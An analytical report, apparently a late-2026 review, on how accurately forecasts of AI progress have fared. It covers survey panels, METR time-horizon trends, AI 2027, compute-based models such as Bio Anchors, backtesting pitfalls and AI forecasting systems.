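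| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and 20 points too low on Cybench. Predicting no change, which was hard to beat in the XPT, would have been less accurate than the medians on every benchmark and on revenue, and more accurate only on public concern.

Two rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model as the survey was starting, so respondents didn't all have the same information. For SWE-bench, the median forecast's skill against the no-change rule is 0.73 if the starting score is 55%, but only 0.23 if it is 72%.

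The near-perfect FrontierMath median also combines forecasts made before o3, whose median was about 30% below the eventual result, with later ones, whose median was about 10% too high. The 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's tests tend to give lower scores, and its best result for o3 was 18.7%.

The OSWorld forecasts show that outcomes can be hard to establish. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the median forecast's error from about six points to nearly 13. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so a score from December isn't strictly comparable with one from January.

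Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had reasoned from the benchmark's apparent difficulty instead of extending its past scores. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Trend extrapolation would have avoided the first mistake, though the survey didn't score extrapolation as a baseline.

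Revenue forecasts missed by the most. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the updated figure. The old figure could therefore account for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

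Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of 684 ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The 81% is limited evidence of good calibration, because the 684 ranges cover only five outcomes and a different result on one benchmark could have moved the figure by several points.

A good score over one year doesn't show who is right about the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later (p = 0.39 for the difference). In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general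 intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP began only in 2025, so most of its questions are still open. The clearest early miss is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark for which the median expert forecast a best 2026 score of 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. It also notes that the question resolves on the highest score, so later and harder sets of problems can't bring the result below 33%.

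That score is based on 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number solved by at least one model.

A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. That is unlikely for any one model, but many models take the test and only the best score counts. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast was wrong under the rules of the question, but three extra problems are weak evidence of how far they misjudged capability.

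The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon also looks too low. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that when the survey closed in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of about three hours, close to the median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

By November the best models were probably well past both forecasts. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Mythos Preview at tasks of roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range at the time. If this is METR's usual 50% horizon, it was about five times the model's 80% horizon. Faisal reports that the newest models can handle tasks that take a work week. At the same ratio, their 80% horizon would be nearly eight hours, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. This estimate is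 rough because Kinniment and colleagues used a different set of tasks in November, but the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours is very unlikely to be right.

### Individual forecasts for 2026

AI Digest is running its survey again, as described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but most of the answers depend on results as of the end of December. Some individual forecasters have already scored their own forecasts.

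Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied just under 20 hours, and she added a few because recent progress looked faster. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

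With a few weeks of the year left, and taking a work week as 40 hours, her January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her revised one was too high by a factor of 2.5. She revised it after seeing an estimate that, as Lee observed at the time, was too imprecise to show whether progress had sped up. She had other reasons to revise, since Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. But her first forecast, which adjusted a long trend slightly upward, has been more accurate than the revised one.

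In January, Cotra also named ten concrete tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing five of them in 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the other five. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the easier ones. It had finished a Pokémon game without special help, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. AI could probably also manage a third, a simple visual novel.

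Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only one, a paper for a top mathematics journal. AI agents had proved more than a dozen open results, but readers doubted that the agents could write them up well enough for such a journal. AI was not close to being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, but her list of tasks is only weak evidence for this. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August it had completed two or three of the easier ones and possibly one of the harder ones, which is roughly on schedule. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She also relied heavily on two AI models to judge the results, and they gave different answers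 on whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

Other forecasts underestimated progress more clearly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports an earlier forecast that the horizon on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and revises it to about 20 times, possibly more than 100. The post also retracts an earlier prediction that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about two, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3.

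### Time horizon extrapolations made in 2025

Trend extrapolation must also be checked against outcomes. When METR published its trend in March 2025, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) recounts that METR also noted a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on just six data points. Projections of both trends can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, whose 50% time horizon METR first estimated at 56 minutes.

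| Model | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 hours | 25 hours | About 40 hours |

The seven-month trend was too low by half after nine months and by a factor of more than six after 19 months. The four-month trend was close at first, but then it was also too low. But in March 2025 a cautious analyst had good reason to prefer the seven-month trend, which covered a longer period, to the four-month trend, which was based on six points. Most people who extrapolated METR's chart would have used the seven-month trend.

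In late 2025 the data could not yet show which trend gave the better forecast, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 21 hours and included the forecasts from both.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't arrived by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

All of these comparisons use METR's tests as the outcome. The seven-month trend underpredicted results on those tests, but people who relied on it could still have overestimated what agents would do in an office, as the company records Naam cites suggest.

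### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, combined trends with a great deal of judgement and made numerical predictions for both compute and capability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Software engineering skill was well behind the scenario. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Compute was mostly on pace, but probably no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The group says it is extremely uncertain about that because companies no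 longer disclose their training compute.

The overall percentage depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category first gives 58–66%, and the group preferred this method because it considers compute less central than capability. That reason is sensible, but the group gave it in the same post as the results, so readers can't tell whether it would have chosen the same method without seeing the results.

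The score for the 80% time horizon also depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the group's published graph contained an error. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's original model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. A forecaster should normally be judged on the published version, since it is the one readers used.

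In autumn 2025, an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, rated *AI 2027* more favorably than the group itself did. It judged the predictions for the middle of the year "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind schedule. The difference between the two assessments is a reason to choose the scoring method before the outcomes are known.

In August 2026 the group graded itself again, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't mean that progress had caught up with the scenario, because the new grade leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly gone well. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall on that measure reflects a wrong starting point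 rather than slow progress. The group's largest error was overestimating public concern about AI, which AI Digest's respondents had also overestimated.

Results from late 2026 are mixed. The original model implied an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of the year. METR's latest 50% horizon is about one work week, and the 80% horizon must be shorter, so the forecast is more than three times too high. But thezvi considers the acceleration METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up research on AI software 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's estimate is similar, at about twofold, but it compares Anthropic's progress with an earlier period and includes causes other than AI.

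In the scenario, the leading company also reaches annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. One of the graders said in a comment at Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when the group graded it, and that valuation was now about on trend.

A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, found AI revenue well below his rough projection of about $100 billion a year. It also marked as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

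### Projections of compute growth

Forecasters have predicted compute more accurately than the capabilities it would produce. The best example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Cotra that estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI. In a recent review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, more or less foresaw the data centre boom and came close on both how much developers would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy.

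The forecasts put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, but Alexander gives the actual rate as 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. A forecast that got hardware exactly right but used the 30% rate would therefore have understated effective compute by a factor of 65.

Alexander traces the mistake to Cotra's main source, which measured efficiency gains on AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. By then researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while language models had much more room to improve. The source's records were accurate but covered the wrong task. Cotra had said she was least certain about this input.

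Extrapolating hardware trends has also produced forecasts that were too high. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that chip sales were growing 3.3-fold a year, and in October it put the growth at 2.5-fold. If sales grew at the October rate, extrapolating from the January estimate for nine months gave a figure 23% too high, which is a small error for this field. Whitfill and colleagues modelled a much larger slowdown, but it is still in the future, so nobody can score their forecast yet.

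### Backtesting and its traps

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so analysts also use backtests. They pick a past date, apply the method using only information available by then, and compare the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for many dates produces a track record. Backtesting works only if no later information influences the forecasts.

Data revisions can change the measured rate of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an improved set of tasks. The estimated horizon of the first GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and that of a later version fell by 57%. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The revisions shortened the implied doubling time between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 6.2 to 4.9 months, although neither model had changed.

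METR revised its estimate of the doubling time for all models since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A backtest using the new figures would give a forecaster in early 2025 a steeper trend than anyone could have seen then.

Revisions can also change whether an old forecast counts as correct. On the original figures, the seven-month trend predicted 2.3 hours for Opus 4.5, which was inside METR's interval. On the revised figures, the same trend predicts 2.4 hours, but the interval starts at 2.8, so the forecast counts as a miss. The revised figures are probably the better measure of what happened, but a backtest should base its forecasts only on the data available at the time. This is possible because METR publishes both versions.

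A subtler mistake is to choose the method after seeing the results. A backtest run today would favour the four-month trend, but in March 2025 it was one of several reasonable options. Suppose an analyst tries 20 useless rules, each with a 10% chance of fitting the past by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A report that presents only the successful rule will look convincing. Analysts usually guard against this by choosing the rule on one stretch of data and testing it on another, or by publishing it before the outcome is known.

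A backtest can overstate the accuracy of even an honestly chosen rule, because analysts test the trends they have heard of, and those are mostly the ones that lasted. Suppose 100 measures are growing steadily, and each trend has a 70% chance of surviving any given year. After five years, about 17 would be left. Extrapolation would have worked every year for those 17, but each would still have a 30% chance of breaking in the next year. METR's chart became famous partly because it kept going up in a straight line, so its past regularity overstates how safe it is to extend.

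Judgement is even harder to backtest than a formula. A formula can at least be run on old data, but people can't forget what they know. Someone asked in 2026 to forecast 2025 as if it were still 2024 will remember that AI won olympiad gold. Panels can therefore build a track record only in real time. Language models have a similar problem. Several papers have reported that AI systems match the best human forecasters on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on those results because many of the papers acknowledge that information about the outcomes may have leaked into their tests.

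There is little historical data for backtesting forecasts of AI capability. METR's trend starts in 2019, but only three of its models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) date from before 2023. A backtest starting in 2023 would have to fit a line to those three points, and the period since then is long enough to test only one full two-year forecast without overlap.

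## Forecasts that join scarce data to judgement

A panel of 300 experts and four years of quarterly chip sales both provide much less evidence than their size suggests, because experts tend to make the same mistakes and growth in one quarter tends to resemble growth in the quarter before.

### How many independent observations there are

Suppose the errors of n experts all have the variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

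(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the whole panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, 300 experts count as about 3.3 independent ones. The first ten count as 2.7, so the other 290 add only 0.6. A margin of error calculated as if all 300 were independent would be more than nine times too narrow.

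The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. At 0.1 the panel would be equivalent to 9.7 independent experts, and at 0.5 to two. Measuring the true value takes many resolved questions, which the field still lacks. The spread of answers in a survey can't replace that measurement, because if everybody overlooks the same thing, all the answers shift together and the spread stays the same. A large panel is still useful for measuring what a profession believes or for comparing groups within it, but averaging its answers doesn't remove a mistake that its members share.

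Records collected over time have a similar problem. Let φ be the autocorrelation, here the correlation between one quarter's deviation from the long-run growth rate and the next quarter's. If the correlation fades to φ² after two quarters, φ³ after three and so on, then n quarters count as roughly

n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent ones. Sixteen quarters with an autocorrelation of 0.7, again an illustrative value, count as about 2.8. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact sum for 16 quarters gives 3.4. Collecting the same data monthly would hardly help. There would be 48 points, but neighbouring months would resemble each other even more, and the formula would give 2.9.

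Neither formula accounts for how few companies produce the figures. Much of the data comes from Nvidia, its five largest customers and a handful of AI developers. Chip orders, cloud revenue and test scores could all weaken within a year or two if one of those developers ran out of money. An analyst who treated these as three separate warnings would count one event three times.

### Where judgement comes in

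No dataset shows how capable AI must be to replace a company's researchers, because no AI has done so yet. A forecaster could extend every trend correctly and would still have to guess that level, and the guess can move the forecast date by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reasoned from the number of operations a human brain performs, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

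Records are also weak evidence of how long a trend will last. Suppose one forecaster thinks a trend has a 5% chance of breaking in any year, and another thinks 20%. Four unbroken years are 81% likely on the first view and 41% likely on the second, so observing them favours the first view by only two to one. Yet the first forecaster would give the trend a 60% chance of surviving another ten years, and the second would give it 11%.

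It isn't always clear whether a trend has broken. One analyst may treat the slowdown in chip sales after 2023 as a break and allow for further breaks, while another may treat 2023 as a single surge and project the later rate forward.

### From compute to a date

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known attempt to combine judgement with data. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with economic effects far beyond those of any recent technology.

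Cotra started by estimating how much compute training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew this, so she used six reference points from biology, such as the computation in a human brain, and spread her probability over a very wide range of requirements. She then forecast how fast spending on the largest training run would grow, computation would get cheaper, and better algorithms would lower the requirement. The model's probability for any year is the share of her probability that falls on requirements developers could afford by then.

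For a single requirement, the arithmetic is

years to wait = log10(compute required ÷ compute affordable now) / (s + h + a)

where s, h and a are the yearly growth of spending, of computation per dollar and of algorithmic efficiency, each in powers of ten. Suppose the requirement is a million times what developers can afford today, so the top of the fraction is 6. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that computation per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which makes h about 0.17. If spending grows 60% a year (s = 0.20) and algorithms improve 2.5-fold (a = 0.40), the wait is about eight years. With 8% growth in spending and a 1.4-fold improvement in algorithms, it is about 17.

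Slow growth also makes the unknown requirement matter more. If the true requirement is 100 times higher than assumed, the first forecaster's date moves by less than three years and the second's by almost six.

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model with the same structure. It replaces the biological reference points with scaling laws, which it extrapolates to estimate the compute that transformative AI would need. The default values for the other inputs continue past trends, and with them the median arrival year was 2036. Epoch AI presented this as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, but its staff did not adopt it as their overall view.

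### When forecasters replace the trends

Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, had forecast several quantities close to these inputs, so one can keep each model's estimate of the requirement and replace its trends with the participants' judgement.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares superforecasters' forecasts with assumptions in Cotra's report. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years from 2025, and the cost of computation to halve every 2.5 years. The superforecasters' medians implied that spending would double every 8.4 years and the cost of computation would halve every 4.1 years. If these rates held from 2025 to 2050, the computation in the largest run a developer could afford would grow about a million-fold on Cotra's numbers and 540-fold on the superforecasters'.

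With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI was about 2090. Cotra's median was 2050 when she published the report, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about one input, algorithmic progress. They expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years, while she expected this to take 2 to 3.5 years. But their question was only about image recognition, and Cotra expected narrow applications to improve more easily than general ones, so the two forecasts are hard to compare.

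The results for the Direct Approach come from Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
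| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Replacing the trends with judgement therefore delayed the median by 29 years for superforecasters and 16 for experts. Spending growth made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the starting cost hardly mattered. The spending ranges don't overlap, although they aren't quite the same kind of range. Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, and the tournament's run from the median 5th-percentile forecast to the median 95th.

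### What developers have spent since

Spending has grown faster than the top of Epoch AI's default range. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, an increase of 250%. An earlier Epoch AI study, which covered the period from 2016, found 2.4-fold annual growth. The lowest estimate comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database to track the record cost of a training run. That record rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or roughly twofold a year. At 11% a year it would have risen by about 40% in that time, and at 20% by about 80%.

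Developers have probably passed the median superforecaster's figure for 2050 some 24 years early, which counts against the forecast even though the participants' growth rates are averages up to 2050. A cost of $35 million in 2024 that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050. The largest runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's researchers put the cost of GPT-4 at $43–50 million, and ten times that is more than $400 million.

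Participants' reasons help explain the miss. Many multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that the recent increases could not last. According to Hadshar, the forecast of $35 million for 2024 was out of date when the tournament closed, because GPT-4 had already cost more. Epoch AI could use research that appeared only after the tournament, including an estimate of GPT-4's cost.

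Cotra's starting point for spending, by contrast, was too high. She had assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, but said in 2022 that this had become less likely. No published estimate has reached that figure yet, though she also expected the most expensive runs to stay unreleased.

Trends were clearly the better guide to spending here. That supports one input to the Direct Approach but doesn't test its most uncertain part, the amount of compute that transformative AI needs. The forecast of 2036 could still be wrong by decades in either direction.

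The participants doubted the models. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as growth in world output of more than 15% in a year. The Direct Approach gives 53% with the superforecasters' own inputs. The median expert gave 16%, compared with 65% from the model with the experts' inputs. If transformative AI by 2070 is possible only if the model is right, these answers imply that the chance of the model being right is about 7% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts.

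The answers were inconsistent, although such comparisons assume consistency. The same superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for the shorter period to 2070. The experts made the same mistake, giving 10% for the period to 2100 and 16% for the period to 2070. One advantage of a formal model is that it can't give an event a higher chance of happening by an earlier date than by a later one.

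### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project produces the most detailed current forecast that combines data with judgement. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The December 2025 version starts with METR's time horizons. The group guesses which horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that would take. It then simulates how soon a developer would get there, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help to researchers. Later stages cover AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and the possible acceleration after that. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of the values and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

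The group expects each doubling of an AI's time horizon to come more easily than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. Nobody knows how much more easily, so the group has to guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this guess, one of 33 parameters, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

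Forecasts also depend on the structure of the model. The December version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*. The group attributes most of that change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. Three months later, new evidence led Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, to bring his median forecast forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

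In August 2026 the group reduced its reliance on time horizons by adding two other ways to locate the milestone. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group trusts most, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

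Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are a twofold uplift today, a 20-fold uplift for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months. Changing one value at a time shows how much the wait depends on each judgement.

| Values | Months to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
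| Threshold of 32-fold | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2-fold | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04-fold | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold is a pure guess, but it turns out to matter least. That is an improvement on time horizons, where the group wasn't sure that any finite value would be enough. Today's uplift matters more and should be measurable, but the evidence conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about fourfold in April 2026.

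The doubling time also relies on opinion, although it looks like an extrapolated trend. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimates of uplift rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

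The group expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, at a time when Anthropic's had been growing tenfold. The guess has held up fairly well so far. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate of 4.7-fold a year.

### Why three similar answers are worth less than three

The uplift, revenue and time horizon methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for more confidence because he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement deserves a little weight, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and each method uses the same model of how capability grows. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.15 independent methods. The group also concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, looked at the simple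 model's results before he set his inputs for uplift.

The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of data. He had made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, and he now thinks his corrected date was better than the model's. In August a third forecaster lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because the model's forecast seemed too certain.

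All of the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The group had not been clear about this before, and some of its earlier forecasts allowed for political delays while others did not. To forecast the actual date, a reader has to add a judgement about regulation.

METR's simpler model is a useful check because it has only eight parameters. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If people work only on the remaining tasks, automation multiplies their output by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99% of them. Extra labour and compute improve the software, and better software raises f. In the median simulation, f reaches 99% in 2032.

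One input is how much effective compute must grow to raise the share of the work that is automated from 50% to 99%. METR's range runs from about a thousandfold to 240-million-fold. In the model, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. At that pace the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, though automation would shorten that time.

METR describes the inputs as educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking around. It would like to backtest the model, but AI did so little research before 2025 that there is hardly any data to test it against. The agreement between the two models therefore shows that the AI Futures Project's dates don't depend on its model's complexity, but both models could still be wrong about how automation works.

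METR also suggests that any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. A sceptic could accept every equation and still expect a much later date because they disagree about how likely progress is to stall.

### Asking a panel what a measurement would mean

Panels can provide more specific judgements than a date. In a pilot survey published soon after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and how particular test results would change their minds.

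The question defined the speedup as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The panellists then had to suppose that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. So most of the gap came from different expectations about what AI would be able to do, or about how much such a result would prove. Both groups would have learned little from a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many panellists already expected one by 2027.

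This division of labour is sensible because a test can establish whether AI can do the month-long projects, and the panel can estimate what would follow. Evaluators also learn which test to build. METR's measured horizon of about a work week would reach a month around the middle of 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. However, METR's tasks are mostly well specified, while the survey's condition was about open-ended research.

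The panellists disagreed far more about consequences. They forecast four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap didn't close when the panellists assumed a threefold or even a tenfold speedup. The experts mostly took the speedup to imply artificial general intelligence, but many superforecasters doubted that even artificial general intelligence would change energy use so quickly.

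With 18 people, one or two different answers could change these medians a lot. METR chose its experts partly for their experience forecasting AI. It calls the results suggestive and notes that the experts don't represent the field.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecasting system could in principle combine data and judgement itself. It can read chip makers' accounts, usage reports and survey results, and redo the forecast whenever a new figure appears. The leading systems break a question into parts, search for recent information, and collect forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and produces a final probability.

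AI systems caught up with skilled human forecasters on short-range questions in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in a separate summer contest, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup.

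The ForecastBench result is the weaker of the two comparisons. The superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters do best in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection is fair. It doesn't apply to Wilson's result, in which people and bots answered the same new questions.

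Copying is a more serious problem for anyone combining sources. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the systems may see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably did better. A system that repeats the market price can be very accurate but adds no information, so averaging its forecast with the market's would count the market twice.

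Running more systems doesn't solve the problem either, since many of them use the same few language models. In Wilson's contest a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far behind the team of the best ten, so adding the weaker bots clearly did more harm than good. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that some developers deliberately include a model whose errors differ from the others'. This probably helps because, by the formula for correlated experts, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.9 independent ones, while ten with a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.2.

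AI systems' strongest advantage is thoroughness. Telling the Future, written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that a system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He now thinks people often rely on judgement only because the full analysis would take too long. That may be true of an election in Ethiopia, for which Preseen's system read the official results in Amharic. Thoroughness helps less when the relevant records don't exist, as with the amount of compute needed to automate research.

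### What nobody has tested at long range

The evidence for AI forecasters comes almost entirely from questions that resolve within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions skew towards the shortest time spans. Forecasts for 2040 need more than good research on the present, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them.

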